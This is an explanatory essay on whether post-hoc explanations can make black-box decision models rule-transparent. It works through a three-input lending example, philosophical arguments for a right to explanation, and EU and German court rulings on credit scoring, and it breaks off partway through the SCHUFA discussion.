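# Can black box models be made rule transparent after training? Post-hoc explanation and accountable high-stakes decisions

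## What a black box is and what it means to know its rules

A black box model is a trained computer model that turns inputs into outputs in a way that even experts with full access to it cannot state in a form people can follow. Organisations use such models to help decide who gets credit, a job, medical treatment or parole. Researchers have developed methods that produce an account of a finished model's behaviour, called a post-hoc explanation. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, traces the field back at least to the early 1990s. People still disagree about whether these explanations amount to knowledge of the model's rules.

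### A lender's model

Suppose a lender's model has three yes/no inputs: whether the applicant has a steady income (I), low debt (D) and a guarantor (G), who promises to pay if the borrower does not. The model approves applicants who have a steady income and low debt, and those who have a guarantor but no steady income. All eight combinations of inputs are equally likely, and the model approves four of them.

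| Row | Steady income (I) | Low debt (D) | Guarantor (G) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | yes | approve |
| 2 | yes | yes | no | approve |
| 3 (the applicant) | yes | no | yes | refuse |
| 4 | yes | no | no | refuse |
| 5 | no | yes | yes | approve |
| 6 | no | yes | no | refuse |
| 7 | no | no | yes | approve |
| 8 | no | no | no | refuse |

One applicant has a steady income, high debt and a guarantor, which is row 3, and the model refuses the loan.

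In this rule, as in many real models, the effect of one input depends on another. A guarantor decides the outcome for people without a steady income and makes no difference to people with one. A points system that gives each input a fixed number of points and approves totals above a cut-off therefore cannot reproduce the table. It would have to give rows 2 and 7 a combined score of more than twice the cut-off, because the model approves both, and rows 3 and 6 a combined score of no more than twice the cut-off, because the model refuses both. But the two combined scores must be equal, because each pair of rows contains exactly one "yes" for each input.

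A model with only three yes/no inputs is not really a black box, since anyone could find its rule by submitting eight test applications. With thirty yes/no inputs, a table of every possible application and its outcome would have 2³⁰ rows, a little over a billion. Such a table could exist in principle, but nobody could learn the rule by reading it.

### Written rules and learned rules

A programmer could write the lender's rule in two lines of code, and would know it before the first application arrived. A trained model gets its rule by another route, which Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, describe for neural networks, a common kind of black box. The developers collect examples with the right answer attached (here, past loans and whether the borrower repaid). They choose the layout of the network and draw its starting weights,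 the adjustable numbers inside it, at random. A loss function L measures how far a prediction falls from the right answer, and the learning algorithm then shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

new wᵢ = old wᵢ − ε · (∂L/∂wᵢ)

Here wᵢ is one weight, ∂L/∂wᵢ is the rate at which the loss changes with that weight, and ε is a small number that sets the size of the step. The algorithm repeats this step many times, and the developers test the result on examples they held back. If it predicts those well, they usually put it to use. Nobody has had to write down a rule about income or debt.

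They end up with a list of numbers. A network consists of units called neurons, each of which computes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a function to the result. In the oldest design, a neuron outputs 1 if the sum exceeds a threshold and 0 if it does not. Three such neurons are enough for the lender's rule, counting "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0. One outputs 1 when I + D exceeds 1.5, another when G − I exceeds 0.5, and the third when at least one of the other two outputs 1. With some patience, a person can work out the rule from these numbers.

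A network with thousands of neurons uses the same kind of arithmetic, but a person can no longer understand it by reading through the calculations. The philosopher Kathleen Creel (2019), in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, points out that someone with the weights and the input could trace every neuron's response to the final output and still not know why the network classified the case as it did, or how much each neuron contributed.

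The contrast between written and learned programs is rough. Creel also discusses climate models, which people write by hand and extend over the years with local fixes that keep the program running but aren't motivated by theory. Such a program may contain a rule that none of its programmers could state. Training, meanwhile, can produce a model as short as a three-line list. It still makes opacity likely, mostly because it makes very large models easy to produce.

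### Secrecy, lack of expertise and complexity

Whatever a model's size, people may not know its rules because a company keeps them secret or because they lack the training to follow them. COMPAS, a score that US courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again after release, is proprietary. Rudin counts proprietary functions as black boxes, along with functions too complicated for any human to comprehend. Even when the rules are open to inspection, a reader may not understand them, as most borrowers would not understand a page of statistics. Creel sets aside secrecy and lack of training and focuses on opacity that remains a problem for skilled people who built the system themselves.

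The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Disclosure solves the problem of secrecy, and an expert adviser can make up for a lack of expertise. In both cases, someone has the rule and could share it. The question of whether some method could extract the rule arises only when the obstacle is complexity, because then nobody has it.

Complex models are hard for experts to understand, both because they have so many parts and interactions and because the parts may not correspond to any concept the experts have. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) notes that the features a network constructs for itself may represent quantities with no clear meaning to scientists in the field. A credit officer who memorized every weight in a model could still be unable to say what many of them measured.

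Much of the philosophical literature on opacity starts from a definition by Paul Humphreys, which Greif quotes and examines in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*. A process is opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know all of its relevant elements, and *essentially* opaque if the person's nature makes knowing them all impossible. On Greif's reading, opacity is a relation between a process and the person trying to know it, and even essential opacity lasts only as long as people have no realistic means of overcoming their limits. That seems right, and it leaves room for post-hoc methods to succeed. "Too complex for experts" means too complex for experts with their present tools, so a tool that simplified a model's workings enough for people to understand, without falsifying them, would make the model less opaque.

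### Three kinds of transparency

Creel divides knowledge of a computational system into three kinds.

Functional transparency is knowledge of the high-level, logical rules by which a system turns a given input into an output. For the lender's model, it means knowing that the model approves people with income and low debt, and people without income who have a guarantor. Rule transparency applies this idea to a trained model and is the degree to which people can know the rules by which the model turns any given input into an output.

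Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out the program's rules. The same rule can be written in different programming languages and organized in different ways, so a person may know the rule without knowing how the program implements it. Errors in the implementation can therefore go unnoticed. Scientists on the Dark Energy Survey, a cosmology project, implemented one model in two standard software packages, compared the results and found coding errors that the field had not known about.

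Run transparency is knowledge of what happened on one occasion, with particular hardware and data. Creel's examples include cosmic rays that corrupt the data of balloon-borne telescopes, and risk scores that take in arrest records already skewed by race. Nobody would find either problem by studying the rule or the code. More humdrum failures belong here too. COMPAS takes over 130 entries per person, and Rudin calculates that if clerks mistype 1% of entries, more than half of all forms will contain an error. (With independent errors the figure is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, about 73%.)

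According to Creel, a system can have any one of the three without the others. The refused applicant might know the lender's whole rule but not know that a clerk had entered the wrong debt. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) applies the scheme to astrophysics and draws on it to recommend considering all three when trying to make a system less opaque. Disputes about post-hoc explanation of lending or parole models are mostly about functional transparency, because nobody can state the rule these models follow.

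### The learning procedure and the learned rule

The term "the algorithm" is confusingly ambiguous. Creel notes that a machine learning system contains at least two algorithms, the one that guides the learning and the decision procedure that results from it. Developers usually know the learning algorithm and can write down its update formula, publish it and run it again. But the formula contains nothing about income or guarantors, and the same formula applied to medical scans would yield a model that detects tumours. A lender who fully discloses the training method therefore reveals very little about how the model treats applicants.

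Developers know a network's training procedure in the sense that they can state and repeat it, but this is less than understanding why it produces what it does. Stein and Raidl distinguish prediction opacity, which concerns what the trained network has encoded, from learning opacity, which concerns how it came to encode it. Researchers can have the complete learning algorithm, data and code and still be unable to predict how training will go. In one experiment they cite, a network learned its task with one method of drawing the starting weights and failed to learn it with another, although the two methods differed in a single parameter.

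### All cases and one case

Knowing the rule for every applicant also differs from knowing why the model decided one application as it did. Someone might learn that the model refused the applicant in row 3 because it refuses anybody with a steady income and high debt. That explanation is true and also covers row 4, but it doesn't show that for people without a steady income, the decision depends only on whether they have a guarantor. Anyone who knows the full rule and the details of the applicant in row 3, however, can work out why the model refused them.

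Creel argues against accounts on which a model is transparent if a person can step through the calculation from an input to its output. A large program may have a few paths that are simple to follow, such as one that leads straight to an error message, but it would be odd to call the whole program transparent because of them. She does accept that LIME, a method that fits a simple model to a black box's behaviour around one case, can provide partial functional transparency, for example by giving a doctor a short list of the symptoms behind a diagnosis of flu. But she grants that the list leaves the overall basis for diagnosing flu as obscure as before, and that the diagnostic system never constructs such a list when it decides. Her definition covers the rules for any given input, so the system's behaviour on cases close to one patient's is a small part of what there is to know.

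### Post-hoc explanation, interpretable models and fidelity

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, divides interpretability into transparency, which concerns how a model works, and post-hoc explanation, which concerns what else one can learn from it. A separate method produces the post-hoc explanation after training and leaves the model unchanged. Lipton sees an advantage in this approach because developers can keep an accurate opaque model and interpret it afterwards. He adds that people explain themselves in much the same way, and that how they make a decision may be distinct from how they explain it. He warns that a method tuned to satisfy its audience may produce plausible but misleading explanations.

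An interpretable model needs no separate explanation, because its complete decision rule is short and plain enough for people to read and apply. Lipton's strictest test is that a person can work through every calculation from the input and the model's parameters to the prediction in reasonable time. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) uses nearly the same test and limits the depth of its decision trees so that they pass. A decision tree is a sequence of yes/no questions ending in an output. Lipton rejects the common practice of calling all trees and linear formulas interpretable, because a deep enough tree or an unwieldy enough list of rules can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. Rudin, who favours interpretable models, thinks no single definition will fit every field.

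Fidelity measures how well an explanation matches the model. Where the explanation itself makes predictions, fidelity is the share of cases on which it and the model agree:

fidelity = (number of cases where explanation and model give the same output) ÷ (number of cases)

*A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (2018) describes fidelity as an accuracy score in which the black box's own output is treated as the right answer. The score depends heavily on which cases are tested, so it is hard to interpret unless those cases are stated. For example, the rule "approve if debt is low", offered as an explanation of the lender's model, agrees with the model on six of eight rows, a fidelity of 75%. It agrees on all four applicants with a steady income but on only two of the other four, which is no better than refusing everybody.

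Fidelity can also conflict with accuracy, the match between predictions and the truth. Suppose that people in row 6, with low debt but neither income nor guarantor, would repay. The model refuses them but the simple rule approves them, so on this row the rule is more accurate because it departs from the model. *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box* (2020) argues that this is a bad result if the black box will stay in use, because an explanation that performs better than the model can hide the model's limitations. A lender who read only the simple rule would not learn that the model wrongly refuses the people in row 6.

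Rudin doubts that high fidelity is worth much even when it is available. She argues that an explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, and one that always agreed would make the original model unnecessary. Her more fundamental objection is that two models can give the same outputs but compute them from different facts. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that its model depended on race, and concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin argues that this does not follow, because age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, and COMPAS may use only those. Whether or not she is right about COMPAS, agreement on outputs is weaker evidence of which rule a model follows when several inputs are correlated.

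Partly for this reason, some writers define "fidelity" more strictly. *Evaluating Explainability* (2025) uses it for how well an explanation aligns with the model's internal workings, which is harder to check than a count of matching outputs because people cannot read those workings. It describes one way around this, which is to apply an explanation method to a model whose decision process people already know, such as a decision tree, and compare the explanation with that process. The lender's model allows the same comparison, with a rule anyone can verify against eight rows.

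## What accountable decisions require people to know

How closely an explanation must match a model, and on which cases, depends on what people want it for. A student planning a career, an auditor looking for discrimination and a minister defending a benefits system need different things, and philosophers have argued for each need separately. Some of their arguments support publishing the whole rule before anyone applies, while others support only telling one person or one auditor the grounds for a decision.

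### Planning and pleading a case

As part of a school reform that began in 2009, Washington, D.C. introduced IMPACT, a complex proprietary model that scored the city's teachers, and drew on the scores when deciding whom to fire. Teachers could find nobody to explain the firings to them. Kate Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, argues that people have a moral right to an explanation from institutions that treat them like this. Her argument has four premises:

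1. People have a weighty interest in "informed self-advocacy", which means being able to put their interests to those who decide about them and to find their way through the rules that apply to them.
2. Opaque decision-making threatens this interest, and the threat is serious in institutions that people cannot avoid and in which some have authority over others.
3. Explanations protect the interest better than other information does, such as bare evidence that something went wrong.
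4. The duty to explain does not cost anyone so much that they could reasonably reject it.

Self-advocacy includes commenting on a proposed rule, planning to meet an existing one, and getting mistakes or unfair decisions corrected. Vredenburgh thinks people need to know the rule and some causal facts about the world, such as what helps borrowers repay, in order to plan. She thinks they need to know the rule and the main reasons for it in order to comment or get decisions corrected. She doesn't usually ask for the causal history of each decision. One of her examples is an Australian government program that looked for overpaid welfare benefits by spreading each person's yearly income evenly across fortnights. It sent mistaken debt notices to seasonal workers, who earned a lot in some fortnights and almost nothing in others. Once campaigners publicised the method, people could get their notices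 corrected without knowing how the program had handled their own file.

The third premise is less obvious than it looks. Kyle Behm, who had a diagnosis of bipolar disorder, applied for several low-skilled service jobs, took a personality test for each and was not hired for any of them. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest score. His father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint on that evidence, without any explanation from the employers. Vredenburgh replies that most people in Behm's position don't have a father who is a lawyer. Someone who learns that an employer turned her down over her credit score probably won't know that the employer treats the score as a sign of trustworthiness, or that the score is a doubtful sign of it.

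Cordasco and Véliz, in the *Journal of Business Ethics*, object that a general duty to explain in detail would make decisions systematically worse when the right criteria have to be discovered rather than laid down in advance. Explanations that serve self-advocacy have to be true and open to independent checking, and in such decisions, they argue, both requirements conflict with accuracy. They think that legality, fairness and trust can justify detailed explanations in some settings, but that self-advocacy alone cannot justify a general right to them. The strength of this objection depends on how much accuracy lenders or parole boards would lose, which is an empirical question and probably differs between the two.

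Vredenburgh responds to concerns about cost by allowing institutions to keep their complex models as long as they give people a high-level description of the rules and access to free experts. She cites methods that build a simpler imitation of a model and test whether the two agree on new inputs, and she concludes that such explanations are possible and cheap. Her fourth premise therefore depends on post-hoc methods working. She acknowledges that for some models these methods may yield only abstract and somewhat inaccurate rules. In those cases, if the stakes are high and the decision distributes harms or entitlements, she would rule out opaque procedures that give people no chance to understand how to comply. If the decision distributes benefits, she allows vaguer explanations, provided that competitors are equally well placed to use them.

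Vaassen (2022), in *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy*, reaches a similar conclusion from fewer premises. He argues that people's ability to shape their lives through deliberate action matters morally. To exercise that ability when a decision could change their lives, they need to know what affects the outcome. People can't learn this from an opaque model, so the model reduces their autonomy even if nothing else is wrong with it. He imagines a system called GOV-1 that selects candidates for all government jobs better than any human or other machine could. Applicants can have a different system reconsider their case, the government answers for mistakes, and people trust GOV-1. But nobody knows how GOV-1 weighs the questionnaire applicants fill in, so a student who wants a government job cannot tell whether to go abroad for a year or stay and work for better grades.

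Vaassen thinks the student doesn't need the whole rule, only patterns that hold across most circumstances, for example that almost nobody gets a job without a university degree. If a Twitter handle without numerals raises the chances of one small group by 0.02%, the student doesn't need to know. The timing of an explanation matters more than its completeness. Kim and Routledge (2021), in *Why a Right to an Explanation of Algorithmic Decision-Making Should Exist*, follow earlier legal writers in separating explanations of how a system works in general from explanations of a specific decision, and point out that nobody can explain a specific decision before it is made. The applicant in row 3 of the lender's table can learn from the grounds of the refusal and try again, but someone still deciding whether to take on debt has no refusal to learn from and needs the general rule, at least in outline.

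### Finding errors and improper grounds

A second argument concerns the people who check decisions. Certain facts, such as race, must not count against an applicant, but a trained model may use them, or stand-ins for them, without anyone intending it. Reviewers can correct only what they can detect, so somebody with the power to correct a decision must be able to find out what it depends on. Ross (2022), in *AI and the expert*, quotes Scott Robbins for a version of this argument and adds that removing race from the data doesn't solve the problem, because a model may combine a postcode with the name of a university into what amounts to a judgment about race.

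Kim and Routledge discuss a case where a general assurance of this kind satisfied nobody. When the Apple Card launched in 2019, David Hansson received a credit limit twenty times his wife Jamie's, although they filed joint tax returns and her credit score was higher. Apple's customer service blamed the algorithm. Goldman Sachs, Apple's partner in the card, stated that it did not base decisions on factors like gender. Even if that was true, the model could have used stand-ins for gender. Kim and Routledge think the company owed her an account of how the system had treated her in particular, including the features it had used.

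A review of this kind requires more precision than planning does, but far fewer people need the result. An auditor can work under a duty of confidentiality, so trade secrets are not a major obstacle. However, a summary that is true of most applicants may omit the exceptions an auditor is looking for. For example, the rule "approve if debt is low" doesn't show that the lender's model applies different standards to people with and without an income.

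People can discover some errors without knowing the rule. Walmsley (2020), in *Artificial intelligence and the value of transparency*, mentions a recruitment tool that Amazon developed and then scrapped, which marked down CVs containing words relating to women. Walmsley suggests that being able to contest a system's outputs may be enough when people cannot learn how it works inside. This is right for some complaints. The applicant in row 3 can ask the lender to check the debt figure without knowing how the model works. If the figure is correct, though, any remaining complaint is about the rule, and the applicant cannot make it without knowing roughly what the rule is. More generally, Vredenburgh points out that an appeals process does little for people who have no idea whether they should appeal. Walmsley himself accepts that judging a trade-off between fairness and accuracy requires knowing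 how far a protected characteristic contributes to the decision.

### Rules that public bodies can state and defend

Governments exercise power over people who cannot choose to deal with someone else. MINT Lab's *Legitimacy, Authority, Democracy, Explanation* summarizes the political philosopher Seth Lazar's argument that such power must meet a publicity requirement, which means that people in general must be able to know about it and challenge it if necessary. If no official can state the rule by which a benefits office or a parole board decides, nobody else can either, and the requirement is not met, however good the decisions are.

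This argument supports the widest disclosure, because citizens have a claim to debate a rule even if it never applies to them. To do so, they need to know the rule and the reasons for it, as Vredenburgh illustrates with US rulemaking. Agencies publish a proposed rule with their reasons and invite comments. She argues that if they simply asked the public whether all internet traffic should receive equal treatment, most people would have no starting point for an answer. She also notes that punishment is widely thought legitimate only if people had a chance to obey the rule beforehand.

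A contribution to Verfassungsblog, a website on constitutional law, proposes a lighter standard for administrative decisions. An agency that uses AI should explain its decisions in ordinary language, as it would if officials had made them unaided, and should remain fully responsible for them. This standard prevents officials from blaming the software, but it works only if they have their own grounds for the decision. If an official adopts a score and then writes reasons to fit it, the explanation given to the citizen may have no connection with how the score was produced.

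### The opacity of human judges

These requirements may hold models to a higher standard than people, as Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018) argue in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*. Judges and managers rely on hunches they cannot articulate and are often mistaken about their own motives, yet society lets them decide and makes do with the reasons they offer. On this view, if a model comes with reasons that are no worse, it is a double standard to insist on more.

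Strong psychological evidence supports the first step. Defenders of the argument cite an experiment by Petter Johansson and colleagues in which participants chose the more attractive of two photographed faces. The experimenter then secretly swapped the pictures and asked the participants to justify their choice. Most did not notice the swap and sincerely gave reasons for a choice they had not made.

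Günther and Kasirzadeh (2022), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, defend holding algorithms and people to different standards in two kinds of situation. Peters (2022), in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, accepts that people often misreport why they decided as they did, but argues that giving a reason can affect what they do next. People who say they believe something tend to commit themselves to thinking and acting that way, partly so that others can predict them. A loan officer who tells one applicant that high debt was the problem comes under some pressure to treat high debt the same way next time, which makes the stated reason more accurate. A post-hoc explanation does not change the model, so it has no such effect. Peters worries that people will still treat it like a person's reasons and expect a commitment behind it.

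He claims only that people are sometimes more transparent than models, and he allows that models may be more trustworthy overall. A model that treats identical applications identically also has an advantage over the many loan officers who do not. But if an explanation of a model is false when someone produces it, it will stay false for as long as the model is in use.

Even if Zerilli and colleagues are right about people, their argument mainly limits how much detail anyone may demand. Selection committees don't describe their members' neural activity to rejected applicants, but they do tell them that their references were unconvincing or their experience too short, and institutions publish the criteria they apply. Vaassen observes that his argument from autonomy applies to both human and machine decision-makers, so it involves no double standard. Committees that keep their criteria secret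 also prevent people from planning.

Ross would instead compare some opaque systems to human experts. Laypeople reasonably defer to doctors and structural engineers whose reasoning they cannot follow, and she thinks people could defer to these systems in the same way. The analogy works for laypeople but is weaker for the profession, because a second doctor can usually examine the first one's reasoning, whereas no second expert can follow a black box model's. Deferring to the model therefore needs a different justification, and the obvious candidate is its track record.

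### Reliability, error rates and input tests

Doctors prescribed paracetamol for decades without fully understanding how it relieves pain. The philosopher Alex John London uses similar cases in medicine to argue against demanding explanations from models, and Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma likewise defend relying on measured reliability. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) build on London's argument in *Justifiability and AI*. They argue that just as people trust a drug because of clinical trials and the standing of the agency that approved it, people can trust a model they don't understand, provided it is reliable and its use has an adequate ethical justification. They compare this to an appeals court, which looks for legal errors and checks whether the stated reasons are sound, without trying to uncover the trial judge's true motives.

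They add that understanding isn't sufficient for trust either. Suppose a simple, open procedure for allocating donor organs is fair except that it reduces the chances of patients who drive red sports cars. Anyone who understood it would trust it less. The example supports their point, but it also seems to help the other side, because people lose their misplaced trust by reading the rule. Overall accuracy figures might never reveal the problem, since few patients drive red sports cars.

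The comparison with drugs also fails because the evidence is different. A drug trial records what happens to patients who take the drug and to patients who don't, but a lender never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid, so its error rate among them is partly guesswork. The court analogy has a similar gap, because an appeals court assesses the trial judge's own reasons, while somebody else has to write the reasons for a black box model's decision. Even if GOV-1 had a perfect record, Vaassen's student would be in the same position.

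In *Transparency*, a chapter of her book *Artificial Justice*, Tatiana Dancy (2023) argues that to justify using an algorithm on people, one must know how accurate it is and how it distributes the risk of error. If it predicts what a person will do, one must also know which facts influence the output. Testers can learn all this without unpacking the code. They can measure accuracy and the distribution of errors across datasets, and can find the influential facts by changing inputs and isolating the variables that make a statistically significant difference.

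A list of influential facts is already part of a rule, so Dancy is closer to the defenders of rule transparency than the slogan about leaving the box closed suggests. How good the list is depends on the test. The lender's model approves two of the four rows with a steady income and two of the four without one. A tester who compared average approval rates would conclude that income makes no difference:

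average effect of income = 2/4 − 2/4 = 0

Yet changing income alone reverses the outcome in rows 2, 3, 6 and 7. Without the income, the person in row 2 would lose the loan and the person in row 3 would gain one, so the two effects cancel. A tester who changes income case by case will notice this. But in a large model, the tester cannot try every combination and has to decide which interactions to look for.

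### Justifying the design

Other critics think that the search for a model's rule focuses on the wrong thing. *The Fallacy of Inscrutability* (Kroll, 2018) argues that no system is wholly inscrutable, because somebody chose to build it for a purpose and judged it fit for that purpose. People can examine those choices, the tests behind them and the results, even when they cannot follow the mechanism. Kroll considers it malpractice for a developer to apply a learning method to data without asking what the result should capture, and he does not accept complexity as an excuse. He is sceptical of individual explanations because they can be "just-so" stories and they divert attention from effects on whole groups and from the power that institutions have over the people they assess.

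In a related argument, *Transparency As Design Publicity* (Loi, Ferrario and Viganò, 2019) holds that an institution has a duty to publish the goal of its model, a measure of how far the model achieves it, and the evidence for that measure. The paper also draws on John Rawls's idea that a just procedure can make its results just. On this view, if a model pursues justifiable goals to a justifiable degree and the institution uses it consistently, every resulting decision has a justification, even those based on mistaken predictions.

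These proposals provide information that a rule alone doesn't. A lender's rule doesn't show whether the lender wanted to predict repayment or profit, and nobody can assess the rule properly without knowing that. But people still need the rule as well as the goals and measurements, as Kroll's own example indicates. He imagines a credit model that has learned to use the quality of a borrower's clothing, which may correlate well with income but doesn't make anyone creditworthy. He says reviewers should reject the model during critical evaluation, but to do so they have to discover that it uses clothing. The published figures might not reveal this, because a model that relied on debt instead could have the same goal and the same measured success.

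Andrew Selbst and Solon Barocas point out that people may know a rule and still see no justification for it, which counts against the defenders of rules. The lender's rule, for example, is completely known. It refuses the applicant in row 3, who has a steady income and a guarantor, but would approve the same person without the income. Some fact about past borrowers may explain this, but no one can tell that from the rule, and an applicant could fairly ask why losing a job should make anyone a better risk. Knowing the rule lets the applicant ask this, but the lender has to answer with reasons that go beyond the model.

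### Gaming

Institutions often resist publishing their rules, arguing that people will exploit them. The applicant in row 3, for example, could leave the income off the form. The model would then approve the loan, even though the chance of repayment had not changed. If many applicants did this, the lender would make worse decisions, and honest applicants might pay higher rates as a result.

But applicants who know the rule may also pay off their debts, which changes the outcome and makes them better borrowers. It would be odd to call that gaming. The risk of gaming is greatest for inputs that people can easily change or misreport, that the institution cannot verify, and that are only loosely connected with what it wants to predict. Knowing a rule about age doesn't help anyone game it. Clothing is easy to change, which is one of Kroll's reasons for wanting it out of a credit model. Vredenburgh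 hopes to reduce gaming by telling people what actually causes good outcomes. A university that knows only that a ranking counts recreational facilities will build a gym, whereas one that understands what improves student welfare may do something more useful. This seems optimistic if the ranking still rewards gyms.

The objection justifies, at most, withholding some inputs from the public, not from an auditor or a court. Institutions have an interest in overstating it, because secrecy also protects bad rules from criticism. The objection also applies only if someone has the rule. With a black box model, an institution can decide whether to publish the rule only after some method has extracted it.

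### Five tests for an explanation

The arguments allow explanations to serve different purposes, but together they raise five questions about any post-hoc method said to supply a model's rule.

1. *Is the stated rule the one the model actually applies?* All the arguments depend on this. Vredenburgh notes that people who act on false explanations change their behaviour and do no better, or fail to hold anyone to account. A high rate of matching outputs is good evidence, though weaker where inputs are correlated, as in the dispute over COMPAS.

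2. *For which cases does it hold?* One refused applicant may need only a statement that is true of similar cases. Planners and citizens need it to hold for people who have not applied yet, and auditors need to know where it stops holding. The debt rule, for example, goes wrong only for applicants without a steady income.

3. *Would another competent method give the same rule?* People can check an explanation independently only if there is some agreement about what a correct one looks like. The rule "approve if there is a guarantor" also matches the lender's model on six rows of eight, just as the debt rule does. The person in row 4, who has an income, high debt and no guarantor, would get the loan by following the debt rule and would waste a favour by following the other. A lender free to choose between two such rules could publish whichever caused it less trouble. Agreement between methods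 isn't proof, because they may share a blind spot, but unexplained disagreement means that at least one of them is misleading.

4. *Can the people concerned use it?* Vaassen imagines telling a rejected candidate which numbered nodes in a network activated which others. The statement could be true and would help nobody. How simple the rule must be depends on who is to use it and with what support. When Indiana automated its welfare system, people received notices citing a "failure to cooperate" and no longer had a caseworker to tell them which document or signature was missing. An explanation that an applicant cannot use alone may serve well with an adviser.

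5. *Does it allow someone to justify the decision or to challenge it?* The rule must mention facts that people can recognise as proper or improper grounds, and somebody must be in a position to defend it or change it. It need not make the decision look good. The lender's full rule meets this test because it gives the applicant in row 3 a definite complaint, namely that the lender would have approved the same application without the income, and the lender must either find a reason for that or give way.

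## What the law requires to be explained

Several legal systems require companies or public bodies to explain automated decisions, so judges and regulators have had to decide what counts as an explanation. They differ over when someone may ask for one and how closely it must follow the model.

### A refused phone contract

A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer, identified in court papers as CK, because an automated assessment by the credit bureau Dun & Bradstreet had rated her as not creditworthy enough. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the bureau to give CK meaningful information about the logic of the assessment. The bureau challenged the order in court, claiming trade secrecy, and lost in October 2019. But the city of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the bureau had already told CK enough, although it had told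 her nothing new since the ruling. CK sued again, and the Vienna Administrative Court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union what the bureau had to tell her. The Court answered on 27 February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

The judgment interprets the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law. Article 22 of the GDPR concerns decisions that rest solely on automated processing and seriously affect someone. Where it permits them, the person can usually demand human intervention, give her view and contest the outcome. Article 15 entitles her to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Neither article mentions a right to an explanation, which appears only in the preamble. *The explanation dialogues* (State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2025) describes an intense academic debate about this right. The Court of Justice has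 now settled that the right exists, reasoning that people cannot fully use their right to contest a decision unless they understand the reasons for it.

According to the court, the bureau must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to CK's data in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. A complete record of every neuron's response, which Creel considers uninformative even for experts, would be insufficient for the same reason. The court also held that a company owes the explanation however complex its system is.

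The judgment says that CK must be able to understand which of her data the bureau used. The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that she must be able to understand how the bureau used them. The press release isn't binding, but explaining how the data were used fits the duty to explain a procedure better than only listing them would.

The court also suggested that the Vienna court could find it sufficient for the bureau to tell CK how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. A statement of which changed inputs would have led to a different outcome is called a counterfactual explanation. For the applicant in row 3 of the lender's table, who has a steady income, high debt and a guarantor, it might be, "With low debt, you would have received the loan." This is true, and the lender can check it by running the model again with debt set to low.

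But the same applicant would also have received the loan without a steady income. The judgment doesn't specify which changes a company must mention, and a lender would probably prefer to mention the debt. The applicant also couldn't learn from either statement that guarantors make no difference to the model's decision for people with a steady income. So a counterfactual can be accurate about one decision but describe very little of the procedure behind it.

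### What "actually applied" could mean for a black box

The word "actually" mattered in CK's case. Dun & Bradstreet had told her that it weighted certain socio-demographic data equally, and the information it sent her suggested very good credit standing, but the assessment behind the phone company's refusal was unfavourable. The Court of Justice held that if the Vienna court confirmed this difference, the bureau had to explain how it had actually made that assessment, rather than describe some other calculation.

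The judgment doesn't address a company that wants to describe its model truthfully but can offer only an approximation. On a strict reading, such a company cannot comply, and since complexity is no excuse, it should not use the model for these decisions. The court doesn't draw that conclusion, and its suggestion about changed data counts against the strict reading, because a company can provide that information without being able to state the whole rule. But a reading that accepts any plausible summary would make the word "actually" pointless.

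A position in between seems more defensible. The court refers to the principles applied to a person's data to obtain "a specific result", which suggests that an approximation must at least be right about the person who receives it. For example, the rule "approve if debt is low" gives the right outcome for the applicant in row 3 but cannot explain the refusal in row 6, because it would have approved that loan. A summary can match the model well on average and still be wrong about one applicant, so a lender would have to check it against each refused application before sending it.

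A summary that passes this check may still name the wrong facts, which was Rudin's objection to ProPublica's imitation of COMPAS. Such a summary would fail the legal test even if its outputs always matched the model's, because the Court of Justice requires that people be able to understand which of their data the system used.

### Trade secrets and who can check the explanation

The Vienna court had wanted CK to be able to verify what the bureau told her. The expert it appointed thought she needed the data used for the score, the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor, and the intervals within which different data receive the same value. The expert also thought the bureau should supply a list of scores produced by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, which CK could have checked for inconsistencies.

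The Court of Justice gave her less than this. A company that believes the information it owes contains trade secrets or other people's data must hand that information to the data protection authority or a court, which must weigh the interests case by case and decide how much the person may see. Austria therefore could not keep a rule that generally denied access whenever it would endanger a business secret.

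This arrangement works well when secrecy is the only obstacle, because an official can read the formula and compare it with the explanation. With a black box model, the official would have to run the model on CK's data, change one input at a time and check whether the company's statements are correct. That requires access to the working model as well as the company's description of it. The GDPR gives data protection authorities the power to demand all the information they need for their tasks, which arguably includes access to the model, but CK has no such power. In practice, finding out whether an explanation of a black box is true depends on an authority with the staff and the inclination to test it.

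### When the right arises: the SCHUFA judgments

SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, supplies banks and landlords with credit scores. This makes it hard to tell who made a decision, because the bank can attribute it to the score and the bureau can say it only supplied a number. In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that producing the score can be an automated decision if a decision about a contract depends heavily on it.

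On 21 October 2026, Germany's Federal Court of Justice applied this ruling in four cases (I ZR 227/25 to 230/25). The claimants had asked SCHUFA in 2023 how it calculated their scores. SCHUFA had sent them tables of scores, rating levels and probabilities that they would meet their obligations, and referred them to the internet for more, as the Berliner Zeitung reports in *Schufa-Urteil* (2026). The appeal court in Dresden ordered SCHUFA to disclose, among other things, how it weighted the most important criteria. The appeal court did not establish whether any bank or other company had rejected a claimant because of a score.

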